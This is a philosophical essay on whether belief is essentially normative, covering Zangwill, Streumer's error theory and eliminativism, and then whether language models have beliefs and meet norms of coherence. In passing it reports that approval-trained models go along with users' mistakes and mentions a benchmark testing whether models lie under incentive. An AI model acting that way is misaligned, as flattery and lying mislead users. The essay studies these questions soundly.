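Zangwill concedes that eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, would follow from a general normative nihilism, on which no positive normative judgment is true (though negative ones, such as "lying is not wrong", can be). Both forms of his view commit him to this. On the strong form, a belief and its requirements are the same thing, so without the requirements there is no belief. On the weak form, every belief necessarily brings requirements with it, so if nobody is subject to any requirements,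 nobody has beliefs.

It is harder to tell whether denying all norms removes belief on the conformity version. Davidson's rational pattern would remain without the norms, but someone who relies on this no longer claims that norms are part of what belief is. Wedgwood can't easily say the same of Ann's disposition, because he describes it in terms of what she ought to give up. If it is never true that she ought to give anything up, he is left with the crude disposition he rejects, that of drawing the conclusion whatever she sees. To avoid this, he would need the purely non-normative description that he concedes may exist.

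Only the evaluative reading escapes the argument without any such adjustment. Ann's state still responds to the sign on the door and still leads her to go out with a shopping bag, so it is still a belief, though our criticisms of it are no longer true. Some defenders of the evaluative reading think that norms necessarily apply to every believer, and so accept the argument's second premise. But they get that premise from a separate principle, which they can drop without changing their account of belief. Similarly, someone who came to think that nothing was normative would stop thinking that people ought to promote pleasure, without concluding that nobody had ever enjoyed anything.

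The argument shows only that three claims can't all be true: people have beliefs, belief essentially involves norms, and nothing is normative. A normativist who is sure that people have beliefs can instead conclude that some things are normative. Koons (2018), in a review of *Unbelievable Errors*, complains that Streumer never considers whether states like belief might be irreducibly normative.

An error theorist, however, has a special reason to prefer the evaluative reading and deny that belief essentially involves norms. Streumer's theory is that normative judgments are *beliefs* that ascribe normative properties, and that all of them are false. If belief essentially involved norms, the theory would imply that there are no beliefs, and so no normative judgments to be false. He could restate the theory as one about sentences, but he would then have to explain how sentences can mean anything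 if nobody believes or intends anything.

A claim much weaker than nihilism also raises the problem. Niko Kolodny thinks that we have no reason to be rational as such. If he is right, and if belief by its nature places people under a genuine "ought" to be rational, then there are no beliefs. But it would be very surprising if an argument about our reasons to be consistent showed that Ann has no views about the shop. It is more sensible to conclude that belief doesn't bring that "ought" with it.

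### The case for denying all norms

Streumer argues by elimination. As Koons sets out the argument, normative judgments can be true or false, so they are not just expressions of feeling. The properties they ascribe can't be identical to properties that we could describe without normative terms. Nor can they be further properties over and above those. So they don't exist. Streumer's principal argument against further properties runs roughly as follows:

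1. Things can't differ in their normative properties unless they also differ in some non-normative way.
2. So for every normative property, there is a non-normative one, perhaps an endlessly complicated one, that necessarily belongs to exactly the same things.
3. Properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are identical.
4. So any normative property would be identical to a non-normative one.

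Koons rejects the principle that properties are identical if they necessarily go together. Being a triangle and being a closed figure whose angles add up to 180 degrees necessarily go together, but the first explains the second, so they are different properties.

Defenders of the consequence view have to reject the principle too. Suppose that when Ann believes that the shop is open, she is under an exact set of requirements that nobody could be under without having that belief. By Streumer's principle, having the belief and being under the requirements would then be the same property. That is the strong form of Zangwill's view, which he gave up because he thought the belief explained the requirements. Anyone who prefers the weak form for that reason therefore already rejects a step in Streumer's main argument. This doesn't refute the error theory, which Streumer might support in other ways,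 but it weakens the threat to the consequence view.

### Norms that an error theorist can keep

Most error theorists are concerned only with morality. They think that moral reasons would have to apply to people regardless of what they want, and that no reasons do. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo argues that reasons for belief are so similar to moral reasons that either both kinds exist or neither does. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, gives the example of someone who hears that the evidence favors the theory of evolution and replies that he doesn't care about evidence. We would say that he should believe the theory anyway, just as we would say that a liar who doesn't care about morality still shouldn't have lied.

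Cuneo thinks that denying reasons for belief has intolerable results. According to Rowland's *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* (2013), one of these is that there could be no arguments for anything. Cuneo also argues that error theorists face a dilemma. If they offer reasons to believe their theory, they contradict it, and if they offer none, the theory is "toothless", since nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting it.

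If moral error theorists can avoid this by keeping reasons for belief, they can keep rational requirements too, and their theory would not threaten belief on any reading. Jonas Olson has tried more than one way to avoid it. In *Error theory and reasons for belief* (2011), he asks how undesirable Cuneo's results are. Murphy reports that by 2014 Olson also accepted an error theory about reasons for belief, but added that "reason" has another, harmless sense. In that sense, saying that Lionel Messi has a reason not to handle the ball during a match means only that handling it would break the rules of soccer.

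In 2018 Olson proposed that reasons for belief are harmless in a similar way, because they depend on belief's function. He takes this function to be carrying correct information that helps people find their way around the world. On this view, the sign on the door is a reason for Ann to believe that the shop is open if a belief based on it would be, to that extent, well formed for a state with that function. An error theorist can accept a truth norm of this sort, because it leaves open whether anyone ought to make sure that beliefs fulfill their function.

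Murphy uses one of Olson's arguments against him. Olson denies that moral claims only report whether actions follow some convention or serve some goal, because "It is morally wrong to cheat on your tax declaration" has a force that "It is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon" lacks. If both only reported conventions, people who didn't care about the conventions could dismiss both. Murphy observes that "It is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien" is just as hard to dismiss as the claim about tax. Olson can't answer that we care more about truth than about table manners, because he rejects that kind of explanation in the moral case.

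*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) raises a different problem for attempts to explain reasons for belief by their connection with truth. In its example, some friends at a party ask a Ouija board for the winning lottery numbers. The board has been wrong about much easier questions, but it has a magical connection to the winning numbers. Someone who trusts it will believe the truth, but still seems irrational. Olson could say that the function of belief depends on how our minds normally work, not on freak connections, but he would then need to say which connections count.

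Côté-Bouchard (2017), in *Belief's own metaethics?*, also holds that objections to normative facts need not apply to facts about which beliefs are justified or rational. In his view, those facts imply norms only in the way that etiquette and law do, and there isn't automatically a reason to conform to such norms. He argues that this view best explains why those facts lack five features that philosophers often ascribe to normative facts. The remark about Tony Blair is a difficulty for him too, since it doesn't sound like a remark about etiquette. But a claim can be hard to dismiss because nearly everyone has some use for true beliefs, and Côté-Bouchard, unlike Olson, can accept that explanation.

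If either of them is right, a constitutive reading could survive the error theory, but only with norms that don't imply an ought. Ann's three beliefs would fail to meet a standard, and perhaps no state could be a belief unless that standard applied to it. Zangwill can't accept this reading, because he uses "norm" in a way that implies an ought. Someone who did accept it would have little left to dispute with Glüer and Wikforss, who never denied that beliefs can meet or fail to meet a standard.

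Sharon Street argued in 2009 against realists, who think that truths about reasons for belief don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A Stockholm University abstract for a talk by Evers summarizes her argument as a dilemma. If realists accept a certain account of the nature of belief, they can't consistently remain realists. If they reject it, they have no scientifically credible explanation of our beliefs about reasons, or of why those beliefs match the independent truths. Evers argues that neither option poses much of a problem for realists.

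On the consequence view, Ann is under certain requirements because of her beliefs. A realist can accept that these requirements depend on her attitudes, and say that they depend on which beliefs she has, not on what she or anyone else thinks of the requirements. Similarly, what Tom owes depends on what he chose to borrow, not on his opinion of debt. If Street is right, norms depend on attitudes, but it doesn't follow that there are no norms. That dependence would still be a problem for the subjection version, which can't explain attitudes by norms that themselves depend on attitudes.

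### Believing that there are no beliefs

Many philosophers set aside arguments for eliminativism, whether from norms or from neuroscience, because they think the view refutes itself. Lynne Baker pressed this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987). As Zangwill summarizes it, the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs, asserts that there are no assertions, and thinks it rational to believe that no beliefs are rational. In Paul Boghossian's 1990 version, someone who says that all attributions of content are false assumes that they can be false, and it seems that only something with content can be false.

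Paul Churchland had already answered an objection of this kind in 1981, with an analogy he credits to Patricia Churchland. Vitalists held that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might argue that nobody can assert that there are no vital spirits, because without one the speaker would be dead. This is a bad argument because it assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which the speaker denies. Similarly, Baker's argument assumes that asserting something requires having beliefs.

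Zangwill calls this reply completely ineffective, but it does show that eliminativism by itself contains no contradiction. The contradiction arises only if we describe the eliminativist in terms she rejects. Opponents of vitalism, however, could point to living things and begin to explain them by chemistry, while eliminativists have much less to say when asked what they are doing when they argue, if they are not expressing beliefs and giving reasons for them. Until they can answer, it is reasonable to doubt their view, but that is a weaker objection than saying it refutes itself.

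### The argument in the first person

Zangwill tries to improve on Baker's argument by putting it in the first person. Instead of describing the eliminativist from outside, he asks what she must think of herself when she accepts her view for a reason. In outline:

1. Anyone who accepts eliminativism because of an argument takes herself to be warranted in accepting it.
2. So she takes herself to be subject to norms on what to think.
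3. Only attitudes such as beliefs and perceptual experiences impose those norms, and anyone who understands the norms knows this.
4. So she takes herself to have attitudes, which is what eliminativism denies.

Ann could think that nobody else is subject to rational norms. But she can't rationally think that it is rational for her to think that nothing, including this very thought, is rational. Zangwill calls this the "normative cogito", after Descartes, who could doubt that John exists but not that he himself does.

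Zangwill concludes that eliminativism must be false, but his argument seems to show only that nobody can rationally accept it. Ann can't rationally accept "The shop is open, but I don't believe that it is" either, though it is often true. It was also true four billion years ago that nobody on Earth believed anything, though nobody could accept it then.

Descartes's argument shows that the thought "I do not exist" is false whenever anyone has it, because having it requires a thinker. To get the same result, Zangwill would have to show that thinking "there are no beliefs" requires a belief. But that is Baker's argument again, and the eliminativist will again reply that whatever she is doing, it isn't believing. Zangwill adds that anyone who reasons is committed to the reality of attitudes and their norms. That may be so, but people can be committed to things that don't exist, just as someone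 who prays is committed to there being a listener whether or not there is one.

According to *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, Christopher Cowie holds that we should always reject self-defeating theories, and he uses this principle to defend reasons for belief even though he thinks they are metaphysically problematic. Like Kozak, he draws on Quine and Putnam's argument for mathematical objects. An opponent of eliminativism could apply his principle to beliefs. The principle is a sensible policy for people who have to reason about something, but rejecting a theory under that policy doesn't make the theory false.

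The eliminativist also does not have to endorse the standards she argues from. She can borrow her opponents' standards and try to show that they lead to the conclusion that there are no standards. Koons recommends reading Streumer in a similar way, as a successor to the ancient Pyrrhonian skeptics, who used arguments to bring about suspension of judgment.

Zangwill presents his argument as a consequence of Normative Essentialism, but much of it doesn't depend on that view. The argument against the claim that there are no reasons for belief requires only that someone who accepts a claim for a reason takes herself to have one. A defender of the evaluative reading can agree with that. The argument against the claim that there are no beliefs also requires a link between beliefs and reasons. The evaluative reading provides one, since a rational belief is at least a belief, and so nobody can consistently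 think that her belief in eliminativism is rational and that she has no beliefs.

But an eliminativist who, like Churchland, expects to keep judging how well people think might claim that her state is justified but is not a belief. To rule this out, Zangwill says that epistemic justification is the norm that applies to people because of their beliefs and experiences. This means that *only* those with attitudes are under epistemic norms, which is different from Normative Essentialism's claim that *everyone* with attitudes is under rational norms.

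The strong form identifies having attitudes with being subject to the norms, so both claims hold. Zangwill prefers the weak form, on which he must separately assume the claim he needs against Churchland, unless the norms are distinctive of attitudes. A defender of the evaluative reading could make the same assumption without thinking that norms are any part of belief. So the self-refutation argument does not favor the constitutive reading over the evaluative one.

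### A theory that nobody can believe

Streumer agrees that there is something wrong with accepting his theory, but he doesn't take this to count against it. He argues that we can't believe it at all:

1. Anyone who understands the error theory well enough to believe it knows that it implies that there is no reason to believe it.
2. Nobody can believe a theory without believing what she takes it to imply.
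3. Nobody can believe something while also believing that there is no reason to believe it.
4. So nobody can believe the error theory.

A theory can be true even if nobody believes it, and Streumer sees no reason why it couldn't also be true if nobody *can* believe it. He says only that the arguments against all the alternatives together seem to show that the error theory is true, because he can't believe the theory either and so couldn't sincerely say that it is true. In his Oxford University Press article, he suggests that eliminativism about belief may be another theory that we can't believe. If so, Zangwill's argument would be evidence about the limits of what we can believe rather than about whether our minds contain beliefs.

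Streumer seems right that being unbelievable is different from being false, but his argument that the theory is unbelievable is doubtful. Its second and third steps are strict conformity conditions, which an error theorist can consistently use because they prescribe nothing, but people don't always meet them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* imagines a student whose professor uses an old skeptical argument to convince her that she has no reason for anything she believes. Presumably she still believes many things. Someone might also believe that a man of 100 is old and a child of two is not, see that this implies that a billionth of a second can make the difference between being old and not, and still refuse to believe that it can.

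Streumer stipulates that he means only full and explicit beliefs. But the paper replies that he wants to use unbelievability to answer ordinary objections to his theory, and those objections use the ordinary notion of belief. One such objection is that we are much surer that someone looking at her hands has a reason to believe she has hands than we are of any long philosophical argument. People who first hear Zeno's arguments against motion can reasonably conclude that they contain a mistake before finding it. Streumer answers that our confidence is what we should expect if we can't believe the error theory, so it is no evidence against the theory.

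Koons points out that a possible explanation of our confidence that there are reasons needn't be the actual one. We may be confident because there are some. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues that even if we can't believe the error theory, we can reason from premises we can believe to the conclusion that the arguments for it can't all be sound.

If the error theory and a constitutive reading were both true, nobody would believe anything, so nobody would believe the error theory. That would be a much simpler reason than Streumer's for why the theory is unbelievable. His explanation requires that people have many beliefs and lose one when they decide that there is no reason for it. So he needs beliefs to exist in a world without norms, which is possible only if norms are not part of what beliefs are.

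## Whether norms of belief apply to language models

Suppose Ann asks a chatbot about the shop, and it replies that the shop is open, that the lights are on whenever the shop is open and, later, that the lights are off. A person who believed all three would be irrational. The chatbot is irrational only if it has beliefs and rational norms apply to them, and the four theses about belief differ on what it would take to meet these conditions.

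### How developers train a language model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network with a huge number of adjustable settings called weights. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two main phases of training in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. In pre-training, developers give the model the beginning of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make that token more probable. After training on an enormous amount of text, the model is very good at continuing a passage but not very useful in conversation. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback,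 developers use the ratings to build a second model that predicts what raters will like, then use its predictions as the reward.

### Fitting the text and aiming at the truth

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that norms of belief apply to some language models but not to others. They judge a system's rationality by its representations of the world and by how those representations lead to what it does. In this sense, a toaster is arational, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. They set aside a thin sense of "rational", in which any AI system is rational if it does its job well.

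One might argue that language models obviously have beliefs, because they know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. Hofweber and colleagues think this is too quick. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about animals. A model could carry information in the same way. They therefore grant that some of a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. For a model that has only been through pre-training, they argue roughly as follows:

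1. Each kind of representational state has its own standard of correctness, and the standard for belief is truth.
2. The standard for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A pre-trained model is only supposed to match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
4. So the standard for its states is how much they help it match the text, not whether they are true.
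5. So none of its states are beliefs.

They support the first step by comparing belief with imagination. If someone imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant when he isn't, the falsehood doesn't make his imagining defective, but it would make a belief defective, even if the belief made him more confident in the kitchen.

The argument is meant to hold even if the language model contains a "world model", a representation of how things are that helps it predict what people write. If a simple but inaccurate world model predicted the text better than an accurate one, it would be doing what it was supposed to do despite being false.

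Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change the standard that applies to a model's states. If raters reward truthful answers, the states can acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs. The same could happen if developers connected the model to the world through a camera, or trained it on text they had selected for being true. Training on text that merely happened to be true would not give the states that function.

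They treat coherence in the same way. Text from the internet is full of contradictions, so consistency could make a pre-trained model worse at its task, whereas people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Once truth is the standard for a model's states, inconsistent states can't all meet it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are generally arational, while models fine-tuned for truthfulness are subject to norms of coherence and can be irrational.

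This view combines elements of two theses about belief. As in the subjection version, a state is a belief partly because it is subject to a norm (here, truth), whether or not it meets that norm. The requirements of coherence follow from the norm of truth, an idea closer to the consequence view.

### Credences from next-token probabilities

Some norms of coherence concern how strongly people believe things. Philosophers measure this strength with a credence, a number between 0 and 1 assigned to a proposition. Language models also produce probabilities, but they assign them to tokens.

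Hofweber and colleagues link the two by what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The basic idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probability it assigns to "yes". They then make two corrections. A model can agree in other ways, such as "yeah" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p), the probability of assent. The probability of dissent, ds(p), is the corresponding sum for "no", "never" and so on. But the model might also avoid the question, so they count only the replies that take a side:

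cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.50 and other forms of assent 0.10, so as(p) is 0.60. It gives "no" 0.13 and other forms of dissent 0.02, so ds(p) is 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to evasive replies. The model's credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. If we count only "yes" and "no", which Hofweber and colleagues accept as a practical shortcut, we get about 0.79.

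The calculation of a model's credence leaves out replies such as "I am quite sure that p". How confident a model sounds ought to match its credence, and we could hardly test whether it does if we had calculated the credence from those same replies.

The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. Suppose that when we ask the same model whether Canberra is *not* the capital, the formula gives 0.40. By the laws of probability, its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but 0.80 and 0.40 add up to 1.20. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from James Joyce to explain what is wrong with this. We can measure the inaccuracy of credences by their Brier score, which is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Credences of 0.80 and 0.40 score 0.20 if Canberra is the capital and 1.00 if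 it isn't. Credences of 0.70 and 0.30 score 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. So if the aim is truth, credences ought to obey the laws of probability.

The formula is simple and applies to any model, but it is unclear whether it measures strength of belief. If a model tends to say "yes" to everything, the formula assigns it a high credence in both a claim and its negation, though this may reflect only its tendency to agree. If rewording a question changes the probability of "yes", the formula seems to measure the model's response to the question rather than its confidence in the proposition. The formula also gives results for a pre-trained model, which, on Hofweber and colleagues' view, has no beliefs. For such a model, the probability of "yes" presumably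 reflects how people tend to answer similar questions in writing.

They also say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up when new evidence comes in. But they doubt that the notion of evidence makes sense for present models, so they don't apply norms of belief revision to them. If they are right about evidence, models lack part of what makes a credence a measure of belief. The doubt looks weaker now than in 2024, since people routinely use models as agents that read files, run tests and change course when a test fails, and a failed test is reasonably good evidence of a mistake in the program.

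Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their account covers only "revealed belief", so it would give the wrong result for a model that can lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, tries to avoid this problem. It treats answers that stay consistent across several related questions as the model's beliefs, then checks whether the model contradicts them when it has an incentive to. This method still relies on what the model says, but a lie would go undetected only if it were consistent across all of those questions.

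### Whether a means to prediction can have truth as its standard

The argument about pre-training has an implausible consequence when applied to people. Natural selection shaped human minds by favoring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If the only standard for a state were the final goal of the process that produced it, a human belief would be correct when it helped someone have children.

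Something can have one function by virtue of serving another. Hearts exist because they help animals survive, but they do this by pumping blood, so a heart that can't pump is defective even if a surgeon keeps the animal alive. Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about language models. Training keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. Representing some physics makes a physics textbook easier to predict, so training can select for states that track the world. Tracking the world would then be part of those states' function, even though the model's overall task is prediction.

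Hofweber and colleagues would say that a useful falsehood is not a defect in a pre-trained model. But falsehoods can be useful to people too, as with the chef's confidence. They would have a stronger argument if they said that writers are often wrong in predictable ways. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, so pre-training would sometimes penalize a model for leaning toward the truth on this subject, because it would predict the text less accurately.

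Even so, a model would be better able to predict both a tourist brochure and an astronaut's memoir if it represented what is true separately from what a given writer thinks. Its representations of what is true might have truth as their standard even if its output doesn't. Whether norms of belief apply could therefore differ from one state of the model to another, which the argument doesn't allow for.

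Pre-training also has its own standard of truth, which concerns text rather than shops or capitals. It scores the model's probabilities by how well they fit the token that comes next, much as the Brier score measures credences against the facts. If some state of the model represents that the next word is probably "space", that state is accurate or inaccurate about the text, and pre-training rewards accuracy. Someone who accepts Hofweber and colleagues' first two steps could conclude that a pre-trained model has beliefs, but only about text.

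### Approval and truth

Raters can reward only what *seems* true to them, which casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning supplies the link to the world that pre-training lacks. Suppose a chatbot says a shop is open, and a rater checks the posted hours and approves, but the owner has closed early for a funeral. The state that produced the false answer has done just what the training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues deny that pre-trained models have beliefs because fitting what people write is not the same as aiming at the truth. The same reasoning applies to fitting what people approve of. They mention this worry about raters but leave it for later work.

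They could appeal to what developers intend. The developers may have told the raters to reward truth, and mistaken ratings don't change that purpose. This would fit what they say about text selected for its truth. But if intentions are enough, they may be enough in pre-training too, since many developers pre-train a model in order to turn it into one that gives true answers. There would then be no distinction between the two kinds of model.

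A better defense starts from why raters approve of an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a standard example from theories of representation, in which toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection kept those states because they helped toads catch flies. Similarly, raters approve of "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, and they can look it up. The answer's truth is then a large part of why training kept the states behind it. The explanation is different on questions that raters can't check, or where they like to be agreed with. Models trained on approval are known for going along with users' mistakes.

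Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass tests. The reward depends more on truth in these cases, though a program can pass the tests and still be wrong. So if training sets standards for a model's states, truth is probably the standard for some subjects more than others. A single model might then have beliefs about arithmetic but not about whether its user's poems are good.

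All of these rewards apply to a model's output, but the norm in question is about its internal states. Fine-tuning may mostly change which of the model's existing states influence its answers. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the states are properly connected to the text. They could add that an old state can acquire a new function through a new use, as feathers that once kept animals warm were later used for flight. That seems plausible, but whether it is true of a particular model depends on what fine-tuning does inside it.

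### Design goals and rational norms

Even if training gives a model's states a standard of truth, that standard may not be a norm of *rationality*. An oven thermometer has a standard of truth, in the sense that its makers designed it to show the actual temperature and it is faulty if it doesn't. If an oven has two thermometers that disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but we wouldn't say that the oven has violated a requirement of consistency.

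Hofweber and colleagues derive consistency from truth in this way, because inconsistent states can't all be correct. To explain why consistency is a rational requirement for a model but not for an oven, they would have to say that the model's states are beliefs and the thermometers' readings aren't. But on their account, the standard of truth separates beliefs from other representations, and the readings have that standard too. They could add that beliefs must also play a part in reasoning, as Glüer and Wikforss think. But then this functional role, much more than the standard set by training, explains why rational norms apply to models and not to ovens.

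Design goals also vary with what the designer wants. A games company might train a model to play a wizard who contradicts himself in every conversation. If requirements of coherence came from training goals, consistency would be a fault in the wizard. Rational requirements don't seem to vary in this way. Ann's three beliefs about the shop would be just as irrational if her parents had brought her up to accept everything her grandmother said, contradictions included.

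Hofweber and colleagues come close to equating design goals with norms of belief when they discuss how to test models. In their view, a model pre-trained on contradictory text and then fine-tuned for truthfulness is under two conflicting norms, so inconsistent answers may show that it is failing to be coherent or that it is succeeding at matching its training text. Such conflicts are normal among design goals, since a bicycle frame has to be both light and strong. But a person who contradicts herself because she grew up with contradictory gossip gets no credit for matching it.

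Developers can also write their goals down. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes an explicit "constitution" for how AI systems form and express beliefs, modeled on the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its models. People can inspect, contest and revise norms that are explicit. This is a sensible proposal for developers, but it doesn't show that the system itself has an obligation. If Papineau is right that norms of belief come from moral and personal values, the obligation may fall entirely on people. A company ought not to sell a medical chatbot that contradicts itself about doses, even if the chatbot has no beliefs.

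### What each thesis requires of a model

On the evaluative reading, we can judge a model's output by norms of truth and consistency without settling whether it believes anything, just as we can call an encyclopedia inconsistent. To show that the model *believes* what it says, we have to show that some of its states have the functional role of beliefs, but not that any norm applies to it. A pre-trained model could therefore have beliefs if its states responded to evidence and fed into reasoning in the right way.

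On the conformity version, the question is whether a model is coherent enough overall. This version fits well with interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behavior well. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to this sort of case for model beliefs is that models can behave very differently after a slight change in wording. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. The second reply has a drawback, because the more a model's answers serve to please, the weaker they are as evidence of what it believes.

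On the consequence view, a model is under rational requirements if it has states with the nature of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues reverse this order, since they hold that a state has to acquire the standard before it can be a belief. On the consequence view, developers' goals would matter only because they help cause the model to have certain states. But Zangwill doesn't say what the nature of belief is, so we can't tell from his view what to look for in a model. If that nature is a functional role, we need the same evidence as on the evaluative reading.

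The subjection version is the hardest to apply. It says a model has beliefs if and only if it is subject to the right requirements, and neither its good reasoning nor its developers' plans seem enough to make it subject to them. Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that models, given their structure, can't have beliefs on a wide range of such views, including those on which belief has a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense and those on which the norm is more robust. Hofweber and colleagues would disagree about fine-tuned models, since they think training can supply the norm. But if training supplies only a design goal, her conclusion is hard to avoid on the more robust accounts.

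Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another route from norms to skepticism, which they take from Grace Helton:

1. A state is a belief only if its owner is obligated to change it in response to strong contrary evidence.
2. Nobody is obligated to do what they can't do.
3. So a state is a belief only if its owner can change it in response to such evidence.

Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the information stored in a model's weights normally stays fixed once people start using it, but they argue that the model can still learn within a conversation. If Ann tells the chatbot that the lights are off and there is a funeral notice on the door, it will probably stop saying that the shop is open. By Helton's argument, a model might therefore have beliefs during a conversation but keep none between conversations. Only a view that ties belief to an obligation has this result. On the evaluative reading,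 the fixed weights would count against stored beliefs only if flexibility were part of belief's functional role.

If folk psychology is mainly a tool for deliberation, as Zangwill thinks, we might also expect a believer to reason about its own beliefs. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often include remarks such as "That contradicts what I said earlier, so I should check." These remarks seem to fit Zangwill's description, but a model might reproduce them because its training text includes many examples of people correcting themselves, without the contradiction having any effect on its answer. We could test this by removing the contradiction, or the remark, and seeing whether the answer changes.

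Some philosophers require more than self-correction. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* follows Bilgrami in holding that anyone committed to a norm must be prepared to criticize herself when she falls short. On this view, a system without such a commitment merely conforms when it does the right thing, and is incompetent but not blameworthy when it does the wrong thing. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) similarly distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility for following them. He argues that language models are highly sensitive to the norms of language but can't own commitments or be accountable for them.

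This seems right about present models if being accountable means bearing the consequences of what one says. But accountability shouldn't be a condition of belief. A two-year-old who looks for her ball under the sofa presumably believes it's there, though she has no idea that she ought to be consistent. Zangwill's theory doesn't make it a condition either, since it requires only that believers be subject to the norms. Self-criticism, if it matters, is more likely to affect whether we can blame a model than whether it believes anything.

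### Criteria that don't start from norms

Most philosophers who argue that language models have beliefs begin by asking whether a model represents the world and whether those representations guide what it does, rather than beginning with norms.

The best-known evidence that language models represent the world comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. Researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position on the board only from the model's internal activity. The probe got the state of a square wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Because this doesn't show that the model *used* the information, the researchers also altered the relevant activity as if a piece had changed color. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude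 from this and much other research that language models represent the world.

They are less sure about belief, because they think it also requires stable dispositions to act. Agents that write software are the strongest case, since they divide a task into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. But their goals come from a user's instructions, and they usually start each session with no memory of the last. I don't think the point about instructions matters much, because an employee's goals at work often come from her boss, and she still has beliefs about how to achieve them.

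*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes more confidently that almost all of the various theories it considers allow agents built on language models to have beliefs and desires. One of the theories it considers is Robert Stalnaker's, on which Ann believes that the shop is open if she is inclined to do things that would generally get her what she wants, provided the shop really is open.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to be like a belief. As a group, such states should be mostly accurate and reasonably coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026), Mendozza and Søgaard tested several of these conditions and found that altering the states reliably changes a model's behavior, but that the states are only moderately coherent. In *Do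 Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), written before he worked with Hofweber, Peter Hase also looked for consistency and sensitivity to new information, but did not ask whether truth was the standard for a model's states.

Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy and coherence only to sort states, much as Timothy Schroeder's engineer sorts drivers by speed, and not as norms the states ought to meet. A state that was accurate only by chance and didn't fit with anything else in the model would be a poor candidate for a belief, whether or not anyone was obliged to improve it. This is a modest conformity condition, which believers can easily meet without being perfectly rational.

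Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infers a single hidden quantity from some of a model's answers, treats it as the model's degree of belief, and tests whether an observer can use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, an observer can. The test improves on the Minimal Assent Connection in one respect, because a number that predicts many different responses is less likely to reflect a habit of saying "yes". Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, defends this approach, which ignores the model's internals, by comparing it with how we understand people, whose behavior we can usually predict from their beliefs without knowing anything about their brains.

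Someone who thinks norms are essential to belief can accept all of these findings and still deny that they are about belief. David Chalmers has suggested the term "quasi-belief" for when we want to leave this question open. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of a believer. On the subjection version, a quasi-belief might lack what makes a state a belief. On the evaluative reading, nothing normative could be missing, so a quasi-belief with the right functional role would be a belief.

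The evaluative reading therefore leaves the question of whether models have beliefs to research. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025) recommends the same approach after rejecting several arguments that models can't have beliefs. I think this is right even for someone drawn to a constitutive reading. We can detect a requirement in a model only through the states that are supposed to bring it about, and we can study those states without first deciding what the model ought to do.

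## How far language models meet the norms of coherence

On the conformity version, a chatbot has no beliefs unless it is coherent enough, so measuring its coherence bears directly on whether it has any. Researchers have tested how well a model's answers to related questions fit together, and whether a change to one answer carries over to others. The results range from almost perfect coherence to a model that denied both a statement and its negation about 40% of the time.

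### A statement and its negation

The simplest test is to ask a model how probable a statement and its negation are, and check whether the two answers add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) ran this test on 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, a premise is followed by a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise proves the hypothesis, rules it out or leaves it open. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

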